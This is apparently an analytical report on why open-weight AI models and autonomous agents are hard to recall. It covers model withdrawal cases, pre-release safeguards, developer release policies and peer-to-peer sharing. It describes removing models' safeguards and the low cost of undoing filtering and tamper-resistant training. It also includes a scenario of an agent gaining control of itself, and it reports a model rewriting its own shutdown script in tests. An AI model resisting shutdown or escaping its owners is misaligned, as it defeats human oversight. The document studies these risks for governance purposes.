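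The developer's interests may also give defenders a way to intervene. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the earnings of an agent's copies. With a shared wallet, the developer can withdraw the money, which hinders the copies. With two wallets, each copy keeps what it needs and passes on part of its surplus, which leaves a trail of payments to the developer. With independent wallets, the copies keep everything. People who want a profit will prefer the first two arrangements, so Qu and colleagues expect those to appear first. The third would appeal to someone who launches an agent as an experiment and then abandons it.

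### When nobody owns the agent

An agent can also lose its owner by accident. Hu and Fangting suggest that the owner might die, lose the keys, or be an online organisation whose members drift away. The blockchain does not record the change. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, after domestic animals that have gone wild, because the agents keep their abilities but nobody watches for their mistakes or takes responsibility for them.

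If the trading firm paid for the server and went out of business, the agent would stop soon after the first missed bill. But if the agent paid the $50 a day from its own $50 million, it could easily cover the rent and would probably keep trading after the firm closed, until it had lost almost everything.

Even then, a gift of $500 to its wallet would pay for another ten days. Hu and Fangting's claim that anyone could revive a bankrupt agent decades later is more convincing for a smart contract than for an AI agent. The blockchain preserves the contract and the balance, but the model, the agent's memory and the sealed key are on other machines that somebody must have kept working. If the chip with the only copy of the key has been scrapped, nobody can spend the $500 either.

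People might have reasons to fund such agents. A fraudster, for instance, could profit from one that keeps promoting a scam. Hu and Long found a more benign motive when they built a website where people design an agent to act for them after death. One participant, whose family honours its ancestors with offerings, liked the idea that grandchildren could send the agent cryptocurrency, because the ancestor could spend it through the agent. The website only drafts and simulates these agents. In the full design, an agent would spend no more than the yield on its endowment and would end only on terms the person had agreed to in advance. Spending $50 a day at a yield of 4% a year would require an endowment of about $456,000.

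Hu and Fangting address ownerless agents by imagining an Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified people vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

Hu and Fangting then attack their own proposal, playing both sides with the help of language models. Thieves could bribe the registry's witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the agents. Someone who already had the keys could hide a real death and keep the income. Worst of all, if a valuable agent passes automatically to an heir when its owner dies, the heir has a reason to kill the owner. More witnesses and a waiting period would help, but each safeguard brings back the kind of institution that blockchains were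 supposed to replace. In the last round, an agent hires people to pose as its owner and heir, and so gains control of itself. Because the scenarios come from this exercise, they show what could go wrong and are not a forecast.

Their fallback is quarantine, in which websites stop listing the agent, stablecoin issuers freeze its tokens and oracles refuse to serve it. They rule out termination because there would be no off switch to inherit. But a careful deployer could provide one by making the agent's key permission expire unless the trading firm renewed it every seven days. The permission would then lapse after the firm disappeared, without a registry of deaths. The wallet contract would also need a way for clients to withdraw the remaining funds. Ayrey considered a more traditional arrangement for Truth Terminal, in which a charitable trust would hold its assets and a board of trustees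 would guide the agent.

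## What happens when a developer tries to take back open weights

An agent whose key permission has lapsed can no longer trade, but anyone with its model's weights can run the same model in another agent. A weights file is stored data, so it doesn't contact the developer, check for a licence or expire. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, people can fine-tune a downloaded model for another purpose, combine it with other models, remove its safeguards, compress it, build it into an agent and pass on the result. They don't need the developer's help, and the developer may never find out.

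### How copies and derivatives spread

Hugging Face is the largest public collection of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million of its models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. *Learning From the Best* (2026) collected its data on 28 February 2026, when the site had 2,669,509 public model repositories.

Many of these models are derivatives, and there are several ways to make one. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples. An adapter is a small file of adjustments that works with the original weights. A merge blends the weights of two or more models. Quantisation stores each number less precisely to make the file smaller. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a laptop.

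Laufer and colleagues traced the 146 known derivatives of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's model (5 fine-tunes and 13 quantised versions), and the other 128 descend from two of those fine-tunes. If IBM deleted the original, all 146 would stay online until their uploaders or Hugging Face removed them.

A warning from IBM might not reach people who use later generations of derivatives. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations away from the original. About a third of the models on Hugging Face have no model card, the page that normally describes a model and its risks. Licences also tend to become more permissive from parent to derivative, sometimes contrary to the original terms.

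Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. They also give a total of over 3 billion, but only the lower figure matches their regional counts.

Neither total shows how many copies exist. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so an automatic test that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year and may leave no lasting copy. But a company can also download a model once and install it on a thousand servers. Other sites, such as ModelScope, distribute models too.

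Counts of derivatives have gaps too. Lambert and Brand relied on a tag that names the parent model, and they left out versions compressed for home computers because these would have inflated the number of fine-tunes. Leaving out the compressed versions makes sense for measuring popularity, but they are some of the hardest copies to recall.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, and the compressed versions made from them. Between January 2024 and March 2026, people uploaded 3,471 such models to Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions, an average of 2.4 per model. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 models, which other accounts turned into about 1,800 compressed versions, an average of more than nine per model.

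Most of the people who compress these models are not the ones who modified them. Only 24% of the producers, who make the modified models, also redistribute them, and some redistributors run semi-automatic systems that take requests from users. Many copies end up on Ollama, a separate registry where users can install a model with one command. A developer who persuades a producer to delete a model still has to deal with other people's copies on at least two sites. The numbers are approximate because an AI model sorted the repositories and nobody checked the results. Models with intact safeguards may spread differently.

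Developers can trace some derivatives without relying on tags. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for inferring which base model a variant came from, and watermarks in the weights that are meant to survive modification. Developers can use both to identify a copy once someone has found it, but not to locate copies on private computers.

### The chance that one copy survives

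Suppose there are n copies of a model, and each deletion succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is:

1 − pⁿ

If each of 500 copies has a 99% chance of being deleted, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. On average, five copies would survive. With only 10 copies, the chance that at least one survives is about 9.6%.

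| Chance of deleting each copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.1% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |

If the developer has a 99% chance of deleting each copy, the chance of deleting every copy falls below 50% once there are 69. To have a 50% chance of deleting all 500, the developer would need about a 99.86% chance of deleting each one.

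In practice, deletions are correlated. If 490 of the 500 copies are on one website that has a 99% chance of removing them all together, those 490 count as a single copy, and the chance that at least one copy survives drops from 99.3% to about 10.5%. Action against a few uploaders could also remove many copies at once, since three accounts published 52% of the compressed versions that 10a Labs found.

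Private copies make the problem harder. If someone has saved the model to a disk at home without telling anyone, nobody knows to ask for its deletion. If one copy has no chance of being deleted, the model is certain to survive, even if the other 499 are deleted. The owner of a private copy can also upload it again, and other people can then copy it.

Even a complete recall would be hard to prove. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, describes verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem. The problem also applies to models that were never published, because ordinary training puts copies on many chips. The largest open models take up about 1 terabyte and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

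### Withdrawals from LLaMA to Mage-Flow

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the model files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people began sharing them over BitTorrent. In March Meta asked GitHub to remove a program that downloaded the files, but copies continued to circulate. Meta could stop approving new researchers, but people could still get the files without applying. In July it published the next version, Llama 2, for general download.

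Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2 in April 2024. The company requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The team behind WizardLM-2 said it had "accidentally missed" the safety testing, and Microsoft deleted the model within hours. By then several people had downloaded it, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, 404 Media reported.

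OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had also started offering WizardLM-2. After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI kept it in its public playground, labelled as experimental, and ran its own toxicity test while people could already use it. WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, so deleting it did not affect Mixtral.

Stability AI, which had helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, asked Hugging Face to remove it soon after its release in October 2022, calling it a leak of the company's intellectual property. Hugging Face's *Report : Legal issue(s)* records that Stability AI later reversed the request. In August 2024, RunwayML, which had published the model, took down its page.

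RunwayML's motive is uncertain. An article in the AI Incident Database says the removal came "seemingly in response to our questions" about companies' role in AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The article calls the removal a major triumph, but the model stayed available on Hugging Face, where a community account uploaded it again under almost the same name. The site showed 2.36 million downloads for that copy. When aki0327 asked in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* for access to the missing original, another user gave the address of a repository with the same content. Many users could keep using the model by changing one line in a program.

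Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio in 2025 had a narrower purpose. Gemma is a family of open models, and AI Studio is a website where people can try Google's models without downloading them. US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and linked to fake news articles. Google replied that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions. VentureBeat quotes Google as saying it built the models "specifically for the developer and research community". Within days of the complaint, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, but Android Authority reported that developers could still use it through Google's programming interface.

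*Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, argues that developers had already put the weights into hundreds of applications, where Google's action had no effect. Blackburn was right about this, although her claim that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma probably confuses downloads with people. She also told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them, which Google couldn't do with copies on other people's computers. But Google had moved the model away from people who were likely to mistake it for a reference tool, rather than attempting a recall, and the surviving copies don't show that this failed.

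The most recent case of a developer withdrawing a model again involves Microsoft. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) announced the company's new image model on 22 July 2026, with 4 billion parameters and a permissive MIT licence. Microsoft later removed three versions of the model from Hugging Face. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* gives no reason for the removal but says that users were sharing mirrors. The uploader of one mirror, *Mage-Flow*, says the files are an unmodified copy saved before the removal and cites the MIT licence as permission to share them. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* offers the model in other file formats, including a compressed one, for a popular image-making program.

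Hosting sites also remove models on their own initiative. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same creator still had another modified GLM-5.3 on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed only one of them. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored".

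Removing an entire account takes down more models at once, but copies may already have spread. Triangle104, one of the three largest redistributors in 10a Labs' study, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, along with its 936 compressed models. 10a Labs says that copies of these persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many. If a model's only compressed version was in that account, the removal may have made it much harder to find.

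### How a hosted model differs

A provider can undo an update to a hosted model by sending users' requests to the previous version. OpenAI began to roll back its flattering GPT-4o update on 28 April 2025, three days after releasing it. Users didn't have to install anything, and those who preferred the flattering version lost it too. The rollback couldn't undo any harm from earlier conversations, but it prevented new ones with the faulty version.

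If OpenAI had published that version as open weights, it could only have recommended that users roll back. Users who disliked the flattery might have replaced their copies, but those who enjoyed it could have kept them, and a company that had built the model into a companion app might have had a commercial reason not to change.

A provider can also switch off a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, including Americans. Microsoft had far less control over WizardLM-2 a few hours after publishing it.

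### What withdrawal can still achieve

Most people use whatever model is easy to install rather than searching old forum posts for one. Some evidence for this comes from GitHub, where 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications that used or recommended models without safeguards. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions, compared with 14% that mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models was used in 30% of the applications, largely because Ollama offered it by default.

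The timing also suggests that convenience mattered more than supply. Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama matured, but Heretic, a tool that removes a model's safeguards with one command, didn't come out until November. In the months after its release, the number of modified models produced rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

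If people choose models for convenience, removing one from a popular registry could reduce its use even though copies survive elsewhere. But many other things changed in 2025, including the quality of the models, so the timing is only suggestive. Counting a model's users before and after a withdrawal would provide much better evidence. If the host allows an identical copy to take the original's place, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the effect may be small. A host could block identical files by comparing hashes, but this would miss compressed versions, which have different hashes.

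Withdrawal can also discourage companies from running a model for customers, which matters most for the largest models. Anyone with a spare hard drive can store a terabyte of weights, but running a model of that size at a useful speed takes expensive specialised hardware, so most people rent access from a hosting company. If the main hosts dropped the model, many users would lose access even though the files survived. But hosts can choose to keep a withdrawn model, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2. The effect would be weaker for small models, because many people can run them at home. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

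Careful developers treat a model's withdrawal as a warning. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026), a study of software that uses pre-trained models, found that changes to a model or its access rules lead developers to move to another one. It proposes that hosting sites publish licence terms and retirement dates in machine-readable form, so that tools can alert developers earlier. Without such alerts, old references to a model can stay in a program's settings or tests long after its developers have stopped using the model.

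Deleting the page is a poor warning. A developer who gets an error message learns that the file is gone, but not whether it was dangerous, unlawful or just out of date. Many will look for a mirror, as users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Mage-Flow did. If the page stayed up without the weights and explained the problem, they could decide whether a mirror was safe to use. The explanation still wouldn't reach the trading firm if it had saved the model on its own server a year earlier and never visited the page again.

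### Why a safer successor doesn't patch old copies

Suppose the trading firm runs an open model that falls for a common scam, and the model's developer publishes a version that doesn't. The firm's agent stays just as vulnerable until the firm hears about the new version, downloads it, repeats any fine-tuning it did on the old one, tests the result and switches the agent over.

If IBM released a corrected Granite model, all 146 derivatives would stay as they were unless their makers rebuilt them. To fix one in the fifth generation, someone would have to repeat each step that led to it on the new base, and the people responsible for those steps may no longer be working on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build on open weights inherit their flaws, including weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

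Some people will choose the old version because it is less safe. A fraudster, for example, has no reason to replace a model that helps with fraud with one that refuses. The *Report* also warns that attackers may study an open model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, so old copies can make newer systems less secure. When Senator Blackburn's office put the same question to Gemini, Google's main consumer model, it didn't invent the allegations, but having a model that handled the question better didn't change the copies of Gemma that people already had.

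In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) predicts that by 2035 the safeguards of today's models will be trivial to bypass, while some of the models' abilities, particularly in biology, will be just as dangerous as they are now. He acknowledges that his list of possible disasters is speculative, but he is right to consider how long a particular ability stays dangerous.

What happens after a developer tries to take back open weights depends partly on how quickly the rest of the world can adapt. Stokel-Walker reports an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. These attacks fail once people update their browsers, so software companies can remove part of the danger without touching the model. Defences against a new pathogen take much longer to reach everyone. This is one reason developers have to consider the most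 dangerous abilities before release.

### Users who need the old model

Permanence also protects people who have done nothing wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights make an AI truly the user's property, rather than something a company lets people use on its own terms. It also acknowledges that they remove a barrier to crime. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to hosted models overnight because of a dispute between the company and the government. A business with a downloaded model could have kept working.

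Researchers need old versions of a model to repeat published experiments exactly, and an auditor who discovers a dangerous flaw needs the faulty version to prove that it existed. Withdrawing a model after a scandal could therefore remove evidence about what went wrong, whether or not the developer intended this. The person who re-uploaded Mage-Flow gave research as the reason.

A model remains available after its developer deletes it only if someone else has saved a copy. A notorious model may have hundreds of mirrors, while a little-used one may disappear when its developer deletes the only public copy. Deletion can therefore hurt people who use a harmless but obscure model more than people who want to misuse a famous one.

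Users of a mirror also have to trust whoever uploaded it. The uploader may claim the copy is unmodified after altering the weights, perhaps to make the model recommend a certain crypto token or insert a security flaw into the code it writes. A user can rule this out by comparing the copy's hash with the original's, but the original hash may have disappeared along with the developer's page. Anyone who depends on an open model would be wise to save the weights and the hash while that page is still online.

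## Measures that must be taken before weights are released

A downloaded copy of a model keeps the abilities it had when it was saved. A developer who doesn't want strangers to have a certain ability therefore has to act before publishing the weights. The developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model so that its safeguards are hard to remove, lock the weights to approved hardware, or open up access in stages. Only hardware locks and staged release let the developer cut off access later, and only until users obtain an unprotected copy of the weights.

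### Filtering the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of words of text. To filter that text, a developer takes roughly these steps:

1. Choose a subject the model shouldn't learn, such as biological weapons.
2. Have a program score every document by how closely it deals with that subject.
3. Remove the documents above a cut-off and train the model on the rest.
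4. Test the finished model on the forbidden subject and on harmless subjects close to it.

The scoring can take little computing. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model, although it also threw out many harmless documents. Correcting a faulty filter takes more, because a developer may discover the fault only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

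Filtering limits what surviving copies can do, but it doesn't let the developer stop them. The limits last only until somebody trains a copy on the missing material, which has been cheap so far. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter in an earlier experiment, on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, would cost less than $100 in computing. The estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable training material, and some attackers would also lack the skill to use it.

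Researchers tested the effect of removing viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predictions about viral proteins but did about as well on other predictions, and the gap on viral proteins was wider for larger models. Further training on the missing proteins closed the gap, at a computing cost of between $47 and $79 for the largest model.

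The cost rose with model size. The largest open language models have about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest protein model in the test. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, it would reach about $80,000 for them, though that is a long way to extrapolate. That sum would deter a casual user but not a well-funded criminal group.

A filtered model can also look up information that was missing from its training. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which a model that had never learned about biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when given a text containing the answer. A hosted service can block such requests, but the owner of a downloaded copy can remove the block.

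Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Hacking is a hard case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The Chinese company Moonshot tried it anyway for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed material about hacking from the training text and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still beat its predecessor, so the measures held back only part of the improvement.

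### Training that resists tampering

Most safety training happens after pretraining. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, or use "unlearning" methods to try to remove information about a subject from it. Anyone with the weights can undo both by fine-tuning the model. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make that fine-tuning slow and expensive.

Casper and colleagues found that even the best of these defences held for only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them, although designers often report that their defences withstand thousands of hostile training examples. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even a defence that survives thousands of steps may delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars.

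Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried building the defence into pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained four models from scratch, the largest with about 1 billion parameters. They filtered out the most medical 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. To simulate an attack, they then trained each model on medical text and measured how much it needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

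The table gives that amount as a multiple of what the attacker needed after ordinary filtering.

| Parameters | Filtering single words as well as documents' topics would miss | Unlearning after pretraining | Suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

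The first column of results is for a finer filter, which removes individual medical words instead of whole documents. Suppression outperformed this filter at every model size, and by a wider margin in larger models. General ability declined little, but knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, declined more.

Even with a twentyfold increase, the attacker needed only about 2.1 million tokens (words or parts of words) for the largest model, roughly 0.01% of its pretraining data. By the end of the longest attacks, suppression also no longer outperformed the finer filter on medical test questions. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining is the right time to intervene, but the largest open models are more than a thousand times bigger than the models tested, and the trend may not hold at that size.

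### Weights that need permission to run

A hardware lock is meant to give the developer some power over copies on other people's computers. Combined with a renewable licence, it could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes only the encrypted file.
2. A user loads the file on a machine with a TEE, which sends the developer an attestation that it is running the approved program.
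3. The developer's server checks the attestation and sends the TEE a decryption key with a 30-day licence.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and answers the user's requests. The user never sees the plain weights.
5. Before the 30 days are up, the program asks for a renewal. If the developer refuses, it deletes the key and stops.

If the trading firm's model turned out to fall for a common scam, the developer could recall it by refusing to renew the licence, and the agent would lose its model within 30 days. If users' licences began on different dates, copies would keep running for an average of 15 days after the developer stopped renewing them. One-hour licences would stop copies much sooner, but a short fault at the developer's server could then stop every honest user's copy too. If the developer went bankrupt and nobody took over the server, every copy would stop permanently.

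The lock works only if users can't read the unencrypted weights. Anyone who could read them could save them to an ordinary disk and run them without the licence check, so the TEE has to hide the model even from the machine's owner. The owner then can't examine the weights, compress them, merge them with another model or share them, and can fine-tune them only if the developer's program allows it. This is close to a hosted service running on the customer's computer. Casper and colleagues therefore don't count hardware locking as open-weight release in the traditional sense.

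They treat locking a model to a trusted execution environment (TEE) as a possible step towards full release, but doubt that it would help outside niche uses. It requires specialised hardware, which poorer developers may be unable to afford. The lock would also have to withstand attackers with physical access to the chip, and current server TEEs are weak against such attacks. If someone extracted the weights even once, the locked model would become an ordinary open one. And if an operator could roll the TEE back to an earlier state, an expired licence might become valid again.

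Other designs have the developer take part in every request. In a split deployment, the user's device runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the others, so turning off the server stops the model. The device and server have to exchange data for each piece of text the model produces, which slows it down. Attackers can also easily reconstruct the server's part of the model if it is small, and researchers don't yet know how much protection a larger part would give.

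Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt requests for it. Current tools can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

A legal licence places no technical limit on the weight files. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 under restrictive terms, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The company could take action against someone who broke the terms, but that person's copy would still work.

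### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer begins with access it can take back. A model might go to a few invited testers, then to the public as a hosted service, then to customers who can fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and finally to anyone who wants the files. Until that last stage, the developer can watch how people use the model and can correct or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer may want to leave customers' fine-tuning unrestricted for a while, to see what realistic misuse looks like before releasing the weights. Letting approved researchers download the weights before public release is much riskier, because the weights can leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did.

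Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Until then, outside developers couldn't inspect, modify or run the model themselves (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed its hacking ability before the weights were due and found it significantly below that of the latest frontier models. Moonshot released the weights as promised. For K3.1 Pro, it again planned to publish the weights within 11 days of the announcement.

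Eleven days of hosted use is long enough to notice some faults. OpenAI began to roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o after three days. But it took more than two years for a serious flaw in Balancer's contracts to surface, and a model may have flaws that are just as obscure. A longer hosted stage would catch more flaws, but it would also keep users dependent on the developer for longer. Hosted use also shows little about what people will do once they can remove the filters, so the developer has to test that separately.

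Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that could make one of the stages permanent. During training, the developer confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small part of the model, and can then remove that part. The developer could offer the complete model to trusted users on its own servers and publish only the reduced version. If the complete model caused trouble, the developer could still switch it off.

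### How developers decide

OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 model card for gpt-oss that once the weights are out, it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. It therefore tested for the worst case by fine-tuning a copy of the model as an attacker might. It released the original after concluding that even the fine-tuned copy stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk in biology and cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. They also note that an attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, which makes the fine-tuning test more important.

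DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models, published a 12-page summary of its own policy on 3 December 2026. The next day, the news site Guancha noticed that the company had removed the document from its website, but readers had already saved copies. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) describes one of them.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) explains that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model.

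DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, separately for each kind of risk. A model with an unremarkable overall ranking can therefore still be in the top tier for hacking. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the tiers.

| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
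|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | A routine assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to a "red line"; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; a test without external guardrails; consideration of a phased release; approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

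The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek has applied its safeguards. If the margin is inadequate, DeepSeek keeps the weights private. But ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. Outsiders may therefore learn that DeepSeek considers a margin sufficient, but not how wide it is.

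DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, all from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The policy separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, which should help, but a committee of employees may find it hard to block a release that the company's business depends on.

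The test without guardrails is the most useful part of the policy because it covers the model as people will download it. DeepSeek's online service filters requests and answers, but those filters don't come with the weights. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI found that one of the company's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails, compared with 12% with them.

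*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to. This distinction is sensible for a hosted model but less reassuring for open weights, because someone can fine-tune a model to change its tendencies.

Other Chinese developers have concentrated on weakening their models. Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. This lets them keep releasing weights, whereas DeepSeek's policy, if the company sticks to it, could prevent a release.

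### Marginal risk

DeepSeek's tiers depend on the idea of marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A developer's estimate of how much difference a release would make depends on which models it compares the new one with. Holding back a model prevents little if an equally capable one is already on thousands of disks, but releasing it could make a large difference if nothing comparable is available.

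Moonshot says it aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. If that frontier includes closed models, the standard is lenient. A closed model's provider can suspend an attacker's account, so a weaker open model may still be the best tool that nobody can take away from the attacker. DeepSeek's comparison with the strongest open model is stricter, because matching that model is enough to trigger a red-line analysis.

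Small additions can also build up. If the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, and companies publish ten more, each 3 points better than the last, the top score rises to 90. DeepSeek tries to account for this in its policy by recording a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

L1 still has a gap. If a competitor published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could rate a slightly weaker one L1 and release it after a routine assessment. The added harm might be small, but a test score doesn't fully measure it, because a model that runs on a laptop can help more attackers than a stronger one that needs a rack of expensive chips.

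### Releasing now or waiting

Open weights let outsiders examine a model directly instead of trusting its developer's description. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that a release can still leave the training data and the history of a model's development hidden. If a developer says it filtered out dangerous material, for example, outsiders may not be able to check this from the weights alone. Casper and colleagues argue that developers should also be open about their methods and evaluations.

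Publishing weights also increases competition, because any company with enough hardware can offer the same model, but the developer doesn't necessarily lose its business. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot could keep selling subscriptions and access to Kimi K3 after other companies began hosting it. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, are less sure that such strategies will be profitable in the long run. They also expect the spread of Chinese open models to change which countries and companies people rely on for AI.

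Open weights also keep users independent of the provider, which would have helped Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Moonshot adds that open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. If DeepSeek starts withholding its strongest models, people who need a local copy will have to use older or weaker ones.

The main argument for delaying release is that a developer can't undo it. How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defences can adapt. Three months may be enough to fix many software flaws but not to prepare for a new pathogen, so for a model that would seriously help someone make one, permanent hosting is a better option than a short delay.

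Delaying the release of weights does less harm if the developer offers the model as a hosted service in the meantime. Most people who want to write code or check their software for flaws can then use it straight away. The delay still hurts people who need the weights themselves, such as researchers studying how the model works inside, organisations that can't send their data elsewhere, and users who don't trust the provider to keep the service running.

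## Models stored, served and trained over peer-to-peer networks

Users who don't trust a provider to keep a model running can pool their own computers in peer-to-peer networks. They use these networks to share weight files, run a model too large for any one member's machine, or train a new model together. Finished downloads still work after a file-sharing network shuts down, but a model that runs on a network becomes unavailable when the network does, and it may be lost permanently if nobody has a complete copy.

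### Sharing weight files

BitTorrent and IPFS (the InterPlanetary File System) let people download a file from one another rather than from a website. Meta's LLaMA spread over BitTorrent in 2023. Both systems identify a file by hashes of its contents, so a downloader can check that the pieces are genuine without trusting the senders. A corrected model would have different hashes, so a developer can't put it under the old identifier.

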